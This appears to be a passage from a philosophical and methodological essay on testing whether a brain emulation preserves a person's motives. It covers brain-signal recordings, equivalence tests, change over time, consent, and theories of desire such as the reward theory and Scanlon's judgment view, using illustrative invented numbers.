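Helen's emulation would remember her earlier sessions, so researchers should compare its first session with her last ones and show it the items in the same order. In the learning task, they could fix in advance what each option would pay on every trial, so that the emulation would get the same results as Helen whenever it made the same choices. They could also include trials in which a computer makes the choice, so that Helen and the emulation would get the same rewards, although people may respond differently to rewards they did not choose.

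The emulation would need a virtual scanner with the same noise and uncomfortable bed, as well as a simulated body in a similar state to Helen's. If she had not eaten for six hours, its stomach, blood sugar and hunger hormones should reflect that. The emulation should also get tired, because one that stayed alert might respond differently towards the end of a session. By halfway through a Night Owls session, volunteers' alertness had dropped by an average of 0.8 points on a nine-point scale.

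Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation could run faster or slower than real time. If it ran ten times as fast while the task stayed at normal speed, a six-second wait for a reward would feel like a minute to the emulation.

#### What money and food would be worth

For a reward to mean the same thing to the emulation, it must have similar consequences. Helen might win $3 and spend it on coffee. If the law did not allow her emulation to own anything, $3 would be worthless to it. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations different levels of service, such as more accurate models, faster running speeds or more frequent backups. An emulation that had to pay to keep running might want money far more than Helen ever did, even if its motives were exactly the same and only its circumstances had changed.

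Researchers could use money that the emulation can spend only on things Helen also bought, such as presents for her children. Donations would be even better, because $3 for the hospice buys the same things whether Helen or the emulation wins it.

Food is harder to compare. If the emulation has a detailed enough body, simulated soup could activate its taste nerves and make it less hungry, so in that sense the soup would be a real reward. With a simpler body, the emulation might see a picture of soup and know that it could never have any. A weak response would then be poor evidence of whether it still liked soup.

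#### When to test

Linssen and Koene argue that uploading could itself change a person's desires, which is a good reason to test the emulation at once. If its responses to Helen's children were already weak in the first session, the scan or the model would be the most likely cause. If they weakened over the next six months, the cause might be its experiences since the upload.

But the first hour might be the worst time to measure the emulation's ordinary motives, because it could be frightened or overjoyed. Researchers could repeat the test after a day, a week and a month. They could also save the emulation's initial state and restart it under calmer conditions, but each restart might create another person who has to go through the same shock.

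Helen could also agree to have her first session as an emulation in a copy of the familiar scanner room, before anyone tells her that the scan has happened. She would know about this arrangement during all her real sessions too, so she would have some of the same doubts in both settings. This might make the two situations more alike, but it would mean deceiving her about her own death, even if only for an hour.

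### A rule for accepting or rejecting an emulation

Researchers first need a measure of how different two recordings are. One simple choice is:

distance = √(average of squared differences between items)

If two recordings differ by 1, −1, 2 and 0 units on four items, the squares are 1, 1, 4 and 0. Their average is 1.5, so the distance is about 1.2.

Suppose researchers divide Helen's eight test sessions into four pairs, each with one hungry session and one fed session, and average each pair. The six distances between these four averages range from 0.8 to 1.3, with a mean of 1.0. They also have recordings from 19 other people, and the person most like Helen is at an average distance of 1.6 from her.

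The emulation then does one hungry session and one fed session. It must meet two conditions. Its average distance from Helen must be no more than 1.3, the largest distance between any two of her own recordings. It must also be closer to Helen than to any of the other 19 people. Here are the results for three possible emulations:

| Emulation | Distance from Helen | Distance from the nearest other person | Result |
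|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 1.7 | Passes |
| B | 1.25 | 1.1 | Fails, because it is more like someone else |
| C | 1.5 | 1.9 | Fails, because it is outside Helen's own range |

Emulation B might have the tastes of an average person. Emulation C is recognisably Helen, but something has changed.

An emulation that matched one of the 20 people at random would match Helen only 5% of the time. But an emulation with average tastes would tend to match whoever was most average, and if that were Helen, it could pass without capturing anything personal about her. The other 19 should therefore be as similar to her as possible, perhaps including people her age from her town, or even her sister.

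Before using this rule on an emulation, researchers should try it on living people. They could treat one pair of Helen's sessions as if it came from an emulation and see whether it passes. If the rule often rejects the real Helen, it is too strict or the recordings are too noisy. Linssen and Koene also suggest using alternative models for comparison. For example, researchers could halve the emulation's response to Helen's children and check that the rule rejects it.

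With 100 items, that altered version might well pass unless each of Helen's 20 main items also had its own test. If a faithful emulation had a 95% chance of passing each of these independent tests, it would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. Allowing two failures would raise this to 92%, but Helen would be unlikely to accept the emulation if the two failed items were her children, so she should decide in advance which items it must not fail.

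### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

The usual scientific test, whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, is the wrong one for an emulation because a builder could pass it by collecting bad data. A noisy enough recording will almost never produce a significant difference.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the emulation differs from the person by an amount that matters. Researchers choose this amount, called the margin, before they see the results. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and accept the emulation only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

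Suppose Helen would start to make noticeably different choices about swimming if her response to it changed by 0.5 units, so the margin is 0.5 in either direction. Three emulations might give these results:

| Difference from Helen | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.52 to 1.12 | No | Not shown |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 to 0.46 | Yes | Yes |
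| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 to 0.96 | Yes | No |

The first emulation passes the usual test only because the recording is noisy. It might want to swim far more than Helen did. The second is measurably different from her, but the difference is too small to matter.

The same method can make the distance rule stricter. Emulation A was 1.15 from Helen, 0.15 more than the average distance between her own recordings. If the margin is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.08, the upper end of the 90% interval is 0.28, so the emulation passes. With a standard error of 0.15, the upper end would be 0.40, and researchers would need more data before accepting it.

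The hardest part is choosing the margin. A margin that is too wide can let a serious change pass, while one that is too narrow would require more recordings than anyone could collect. Researchers could base the margin on how much Helen's signals differ between things she always picks and things she only usually picks. This estimate would be rough, because brain signals predict individual choices poorly.

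### When the person changes before the scan

Helen might make her recordings at 55 and die at 80. Her emulation would be built from her brain at 80, so it should resemble her at that age. If it no longer cares about sea swimming, she may have stopped caring about it herself before she died.

Brain responses can change much sooner than that. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports gradual change in the volunteers of the Natural Scenes Dataset, even in an area that handles basic vision. *Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen* reports changes in the brains of people who had worn a cast, including in part of the striatum. Neither study measured motives, but they make it risky to assume that value signals stay fixed for decades.

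Researchers could use Helen's follow-up sessions to estimate how fast she is changing. Suppose the average squared distance between her recordings is 1.0 when they are a few weeks apart and grows by 0.2 for each year between them. After five years it would be 2.0, giving a typical distance of 1.4. That is more than her original range of 1.3, so a perfect emulation would probably fail. After eight years the typical distance would be 1.6, and she would be as far from her old recordings as the most similar stranger was.

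These numbers are invented, and the true rate for value signals is unknown. *The individuality of single-frame functional brain connectivity* uses scans of the same people taken over about ten days, 18 months apart, and annually for five years. Repeating a value task on a similar schedule would give a first estimate of that rate.

Four follow-up sessions a year would help with gradual change, and Helen would need to update her items if she had a grandchild or lost her faith. Sudden changes are harder to handle because a stroke, for example, could alter her motives in the week before the scan, leaving no chance to record her again. Even if she could be scanned while terminally ill, her responses might reflect pain, morphine or fear, and the responses of an emulation with a healthy simulated body might differ from hers for good reasons.

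She might also prefer the emulation to resemble her as she was before she became ill. Recordings from that time could show what had changed, but adjusting the emulation to match them would be a kind of treatment.

### Consent and privacy

Volunteers for Individual Brain Charting agreed to let researchers share their data without names, and the project removed their faces from the images. Courtois NeuroMod also blanks out teeth and ears. These measures would do little to hide Helen's identity, because photographs of her children and a list of her favourite charities would identify her. Her recordings also have to stay linked to her name, or nobody could use them to check her emulation.

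The recordings might reveal that the person has an addiction, a prejudice or a favorite child, so her children would also have an interest in what happens to the data. An independent party could hold the recordings and publish whether the emulation passed, but not how it responded to each item.

Someone could also use the data to harm the emulation. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom. Attackers who had a detailed record of what Helen loves and fears most would know exactly what to threaten. Linssen and Koene also note that outsiders could read an emulation's neural activity far more easily than a living person's, so the synthetic recordings would need as much protection as the originals.

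Helen can consent to the recordings, but it is less clear that she can consent to the tests on her emulation's behalf. A faulty emulation could avoid being found out if it is allowed to refuse the tests, but if it isn't, researchers might be examining a person's private desires against their will. Helen should at least put in writing who may open the recordings, whether the emulation can see or delete them, and what will happen to it if it fails the tests.

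## Whether matching signals would show that motives were preserved

If an emulation passed every test of its value signals, its builders would want to tell the family that it still had the person's motives. Their argument would have two premises and a conclusion:

1. The emulation's value signals match the person's.
2. Value signals of this kind either are motives or reliably indicate them.
3. Therefore, the emulation's motives match the person's.

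Recordings can support only the first premise, and only for what researchers tested. The second premise depends partly on neuroscience and partly on what a motive is, which philosophers dispute.

The second premise has to be true of both the person and the emulation. Experiments might show that vmPFC activity reliably indicates what living people want, but living people's brains all work in roughly the same way, and the test is supposed to find out whether the emulation works that way too. If a fault had cut off the emulation's vmPFC from the circuits that make decisions, the signal there could match the person's perfectly and have no connection to what the emulation would do. Researchers could check for this, as in lesion and stimulation studies, by changing the signal in the emulation and seeing whether its choices changed.

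### The reward theory of desire

The best case for the second premise comes from the reward theory of desire (philosophers usually write about desires rather than motives). According to this theory, wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward. Timothy Schroeder set out the theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

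Here, "reward" means anything that can trigger reward learning, which makes a person more likely to repeat whatever led to it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a beginning dancer who steps back at the right moment. His partner smiles, his brain releases a learning signal, and he becomes more likely to repeat the step. According to the reward theory, Juan wants something that the smile signifies, such as his partner's approval.

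People recognise desires by their effects, since desires make them act, feel pleased or disappointed, and notice certain things. Schroeder argues that a single brain structure, the dopamine reward system, causes all of these effects, so desires must be states of that system. This argument for the theory resembles the way chemists discovered that water is H₂O. People could already recognise water by its properties, and chemists found out which substance had them.

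If a desire is a lasting feature of how the reward system is organised, it can stay the same while its effects vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that someone may be readier to help a child when cheerful and wide awake than when sad and sleepy, without caring any less about the child. This could explain why the Night Owls volunteers' reward responses changed so much from one evening to the next, although their main concerns presumably did not.

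Even if the reward theory is true, the learning signal is not the desire itself, so a matching signal is only evidence of a matching desire. Pober compares a lasting desire to a light bulb with a switch. Seeing or thinking of the thing you want flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light. A scanner or electrode records only the light, and two differently wired bulbs can shine equally brightly. Researchers could look for better evidence inside the emulation, for example by activating its representation of a brother and tracing whether and how this produces a learning signal.

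#### Expected and received rewards

Supporters of the theory disagree about which part of the reward system matters. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with how that system responds when rewards arrive, while Pober identifies them with the rewards it predicts.

Pober's example is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later, the sight of the wrapper makes his mouth water, but the bar tastes far too sweet to him. On the original theory, Homer did not want the bar, because it gave him no reward. He wanted the taste he remembered and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar very much and was disappointed.

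Pober also argues that a desire has to make someone act before the reward arrives, when only the expectation of reward can cause the action. Arpaly and Schroeder object that an expectation can be false, whereas a desire is neither true nor false. Pober replies that desires already involve representations, so there is no good reason they could not represent the future too.

This disagreement could change how an emulation is judged. Suppose a former smoker's emulation responds twice as strongly as he did to the smell of smoke, but the same as he did to smoking itself. Pober would conclude that its desire to smoke is stronger than his. Arpaly and Schroeder would say that its desires are the same but its reward system predicts too much reward, which is how they explain addiction. Pober's version is more useful for judging an emulation, because a motive here means what someone is disposed to seek,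 and this emulation would be more likely than he was to buy cigarettes.

#### Objections to the theory

A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder blurs two meanings of "reward". In everyday speech, a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Discovering how reinforcement works might therefore reveal nothing about rewards in the everyday sense, or about desire. Schroeder could drop the everyday meaning and rely only on the claim that the reward system causes the effects people associate with desire, but the theory would then depend more heavily on the neuroscience.

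Concluding from matching signals that motives were preserved is risky, because researchers still dispute what dopamine does. Pober notes that some doubt that the brain structures Schroeder identifies compute reward at all. The effects of desire could also come from several unrelated systems. "Jade" turned out to be a name for two different minerals, and some philosophers conclude that a science should drop such a term. If desire were similar, a match in one system would show only that part of a person's motives had survived.

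Other critics, including Michael Bratman, think the theory leaves out what is essential to desire. It implies that a creature could want sunny days as long as they drove its learning, even if it never felt good about them and would do nothing to bring one about. Defenders can reply that science often corrects ordinary ideas about what is essential to a thing. Even so, few families would be satisfied with an emulation that wanted to see them only in the sense that seeing them drove its learning.

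### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. If this is right, an emulation that would act as the person would have in every possible situation has the person's desires, even if the signals in its striatum don't match the person's.

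However, nobody can test every possible situation. The emulation that restrained a craving for wine behaved just like its original at dinner, but it was disposed to give in when tired. Someone who accepts the action theory could therefore still use value signals to predict behaviour the tests did not cover.

The theory also has trouble with behaviour that seems to have no desire behind it. Warren Quinn imagined a man, usually known as Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees. He gets no pleasure from it and can't give any reason for it. He seems to have a strange compulsion rather than a desire to turn on radios. If a software fault made an emulation behave like this, its value signals might show that it had not acquired a new motive. (Pober admits that the reward theory might have trouble with a different Radioman, whose reward system did respond to radios but who was otherwise the same.)

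People also want things they can't affect, such as a committee deciding in their favour regardless of what they do. Some action theorists call these wishes rather than desires. But if a woman hopes every day that her brother's cancer will not return, her emulation should hope so too. They may both be unable to do anything about it, so a behavioural test could easily miss the loss of that hope, while a recording of their brain responses to news of his health might detect it.

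### The dispute over brain evidence in economics

Economists have had a similar argument about brain evidence. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued against using it in their 2008 chapter *The Case for Mindless Economics*. According to *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012), the chapter claims that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and that two theories that predict the same choices should count as the same theory.

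Pesendorfer's slides for *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* illustrate the reasoning with risk aversion. A neuroscientist might attribute it to fear and activity in the amygdala. To an economist, risk aversion means that each extra dollar adds less to a person's utility than the one before. The economist's model doesn't describe the amygdala, so evidence about the amygdala can't refute it.

Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that this is partly just a definition of economics, and that brain data can predict choices. He cites an experiment he worked on about ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. People with less ambiguity aversion had less activity in the right OFC. The researchers extended this relationship to zero activity, which implied an ambiguity parameter of 0.85 for patients with OFC damage. The patients' choices gave 0.82.

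That prediction is impressive, although two numbers can agree partly by luck, and it concerned a group of patients rather than any one person. Camerer also mentions a study by Knutson and colleagues in which brain activity modestly improved predictions of what people would buy, even after accounting for their stated preferences. This suggests that scans can provide some information that a questionnaire doesn't.

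Dietrich and List reject Gul and Pesendorfer's claims for a different reason, which is that people can make the same choices from different motives. They use Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who likes big apples. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and small ones. The guest might be following a rule of politeness or trying to win the host's approval, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which.

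If the original person was polite out of concern for others and the emulation is polite only because people are judging it, the emulation may become selfish once the tests are over. Value signals might reveal this, but researchers would have to compare the emulation's response to other people's enjoyment with its response to praise, instead of recording its response to apples.

Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, their argument would not settle whether motives survive in an emulation. As Dietrich and List point out, an economist can ignore mental states in professional work and still believe that they exist.

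### Judgments, commitments and self-conception

T. M. Scanlon argues that the desires that move people to act are judgments about what they have reason to do. If so, an emulation could have the same value signals as the person without making the same judgments, and so without having the same motives.

Suppose Samuel gave up meat 30 years ago because he thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food, but he still loves the smell of bacon. His emulation responds to bacon exactly as he did, but no longer thinks eating it is wrong. A comparison of their responses to food would find a perfect match, even though the emulation would now eat bacon.

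A reward theorist could reply that the researchers ran the wrong test. If Samuel's conviction moved him to act, he must have wanted not to harm animals, so his reward system should have responded to signs that he was harming or sparing them. This is a good reply for commitments that researchers can present as pictures or choices. But it assumes that a judgment can motivate someone only through the reward system, which Scanlon would dispute.

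People also have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to form them is part of what makes someone a person. Samuel might wish he did not crave bacon, while his emulation is happy to crave it. The craving and the signal it produces could be the same in both. Samuel's view of himself as someone who keeps his word might be equally hard to detect, since it may affect his behaviour only when keeping a promise becomes difficult.

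Signals can also match when the person and the emulation have different purposes. Samuel wanted money to help his brother, and his emulation may want it to buy a faster computer. Both respond to winning $3, but only Samuel should lose interest on learning that the money can never reach his brother, which researchers could test directly. For convictions and promises, they would mostly have to ask the emulation for its reasons and watch what it does when acting on them requires a sacrifice.

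Some philosophers hold that someone wants a thing if they have enough of the usual signs of wanting it, such as trying to get it, enjoying it, thinking it good and noticing news about it. On these holistic theories, no single sign is essential. This seems the most sensible approach to checking an emulation, because it doesn't rely entirely on one disputed theory. A match in value signals would then count as one sign among several.

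### Reverse inference

Even if value signals accompany motives, the same activity may also accompany other things. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006) points out in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* that such inferences are not logically valid, because a region can be active for more than one reason. They can still provide evidence, but only to the extent that the region is selective, meaning it responds to the process in question and seldom to anything else.

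Bayes' rule shows how much evidence they provide:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The emulation of the woman who loved dogs might be terrified of them. Suppose the ventral striatum responds strongly to 80% of the things people love and 40% of the things they fear. If researchers initially thought the emulation was equally likely to love or fear dogs, a strong response to a dog would raise the probability that it loves them from 50% to 67% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.4)). If the region responded strongly to only 5% of feared things, the probability would rise to 94%.

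Ignoring selectivity can lead to unsupported conclusions. In 2011, a *New York Times* article used activity in the insula to argue that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists pointed out in a letter to the paper that a brain region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, and that studies of decision making link the insula more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

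Researchers checking an emulation would have an advantage over that article, because they could measure selectivity in the original person. If one pattern of activity appeared when Samuel saw things he loved, and almost never when he saw things he feared or merely recognised, finding the same pattern in his emulation would be much better evidence than finding activity in the same region. The researchers should also measure how selective the pattern is in the emulation, using things it plainly seeks or avoids.

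### How much a match should change someone's mind

The same rule applies to the whole comparison. The probabilities in this table are invented, and they assume that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the motives survived or did not:

| Kind of test | Chance of a match if motives survived | Chance of a match if they did not | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
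|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that most people share | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Selective, personal responses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Signals the builders had fitted | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The first test is more useful when the emulation fails it. A match raises confidence that the motives were preserved by only 10 percentage points, while a mismatch lowers it by 30, because an emulation with the right motives would rarely fail such an easy test. Fitting the emulation to the person's signals makes a match likely, with about the same probability whether or not the motives were preserved, so either result then changes that confidence very little.

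The second row also assumes that the signals indicate motives. Suppose someone is only 50% sure of that. If the signals have nothing to do with motives, an emulation might match 90% of the time even if its motives had changed completely. The overall chance of a match when motives were not preserved is then the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.5. A match raises confidence that motives were preserved only to 0.64 (0.9/(0.9 + 0.5)).

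Repeating the test would hardly raise confidence that motives were preserved. Even unlimited matches on independent tests with the same probabilities could not raise it above two-thirds, because someone who doubts that the signals indicate motives would expect those matches anyway. Researchers would need a different kind of evidence to go higher, such as experiments in which changing the signal changes what people seek, or tests of the emulation's behaviour.

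### When signals and behaviour agree or disagree

Combining signals with behaviour gives four possible results.

If the emulation's choices and value signals both match the person's, the person's motives have probably survived, at least the ones that researchers tested. An emulation that wanted something else could still match both, but this would be much harder than matching only one. The evidence is strongest if the behavioural tests include commitments that require the emulation to give up something it values, and situations where it thinks nobody is watching.

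If the signals match but the behaviour differs, the reward theory and the action theory lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Samuel's emulation responds to pictures of his brother as strongly as Samuel did, but never calls him. A reward theorist would say that the emulation still cares about his brother and that something is preventing it from acting. An action theorist would first ask what the emulation believes. If it thinks Samuel's brother regards it as a fraud and would be upset by a call, its behaviour could come from the same concern that made Samuel call every week. Researchers could test this by arranging for the brother to invite a call. If the emulation still didn't call, they should suspect that a fault is stopping it from acting on what it values, or that it has lost a commitment Samuel had. In practical terms, the emulation would lack Samuel's motive even if the signals in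 its striatum matched his.

If the behaviour matches but the signals differ, the emulation may be making Samuel's choices for different reasons, like the one that restrained its craving for wine, or it may be remembering how he behaved and imitating him. But a faithful copy could also show this mismatch if its builders had replaced the chemistry of dopamine with a calculation that has exactly the same effects on learning and choice. A synthetic voltammetry trace would then be flat, because there would be no simulated dopamine to measure. According to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, this emulation could have all of Samuel's motives. Dietrich and List accept functionalism. Pober also defines the reward system by what it does, so the desires could survive the change on his theory too.

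The body can have a similar effect. An emulation without a stomach might respond weakly to food because it is never hungry, yet still choose Samuel's favourite restaurant when friends visit. If the missing stomach is the cause, simulating hunger should restore the response.

Builders could blame any mismatch on the emulation's different hardware, so they should state before the test which signals will differ, in which direction and by roughly how much. The lack of a stomach might explain why the emulation responds weakly to food, but not why it responds weakly to the person's brother. If a difference falls outside the builders' prediction, researchers should test the emulation when it is tired, stressed or tempted.

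If both the signals and the behaviour differ, the simplest explanation is that the motives have changed. An error in the forward model could explain the difference in signals, but not the difference in behaviour. But a faithful copy that never felt hungry or could not own anything might differ in both when tested on food or money. Researchers should correct the emulation's body and circumstances and test it again before they conclude that Samuel's motives are gone.
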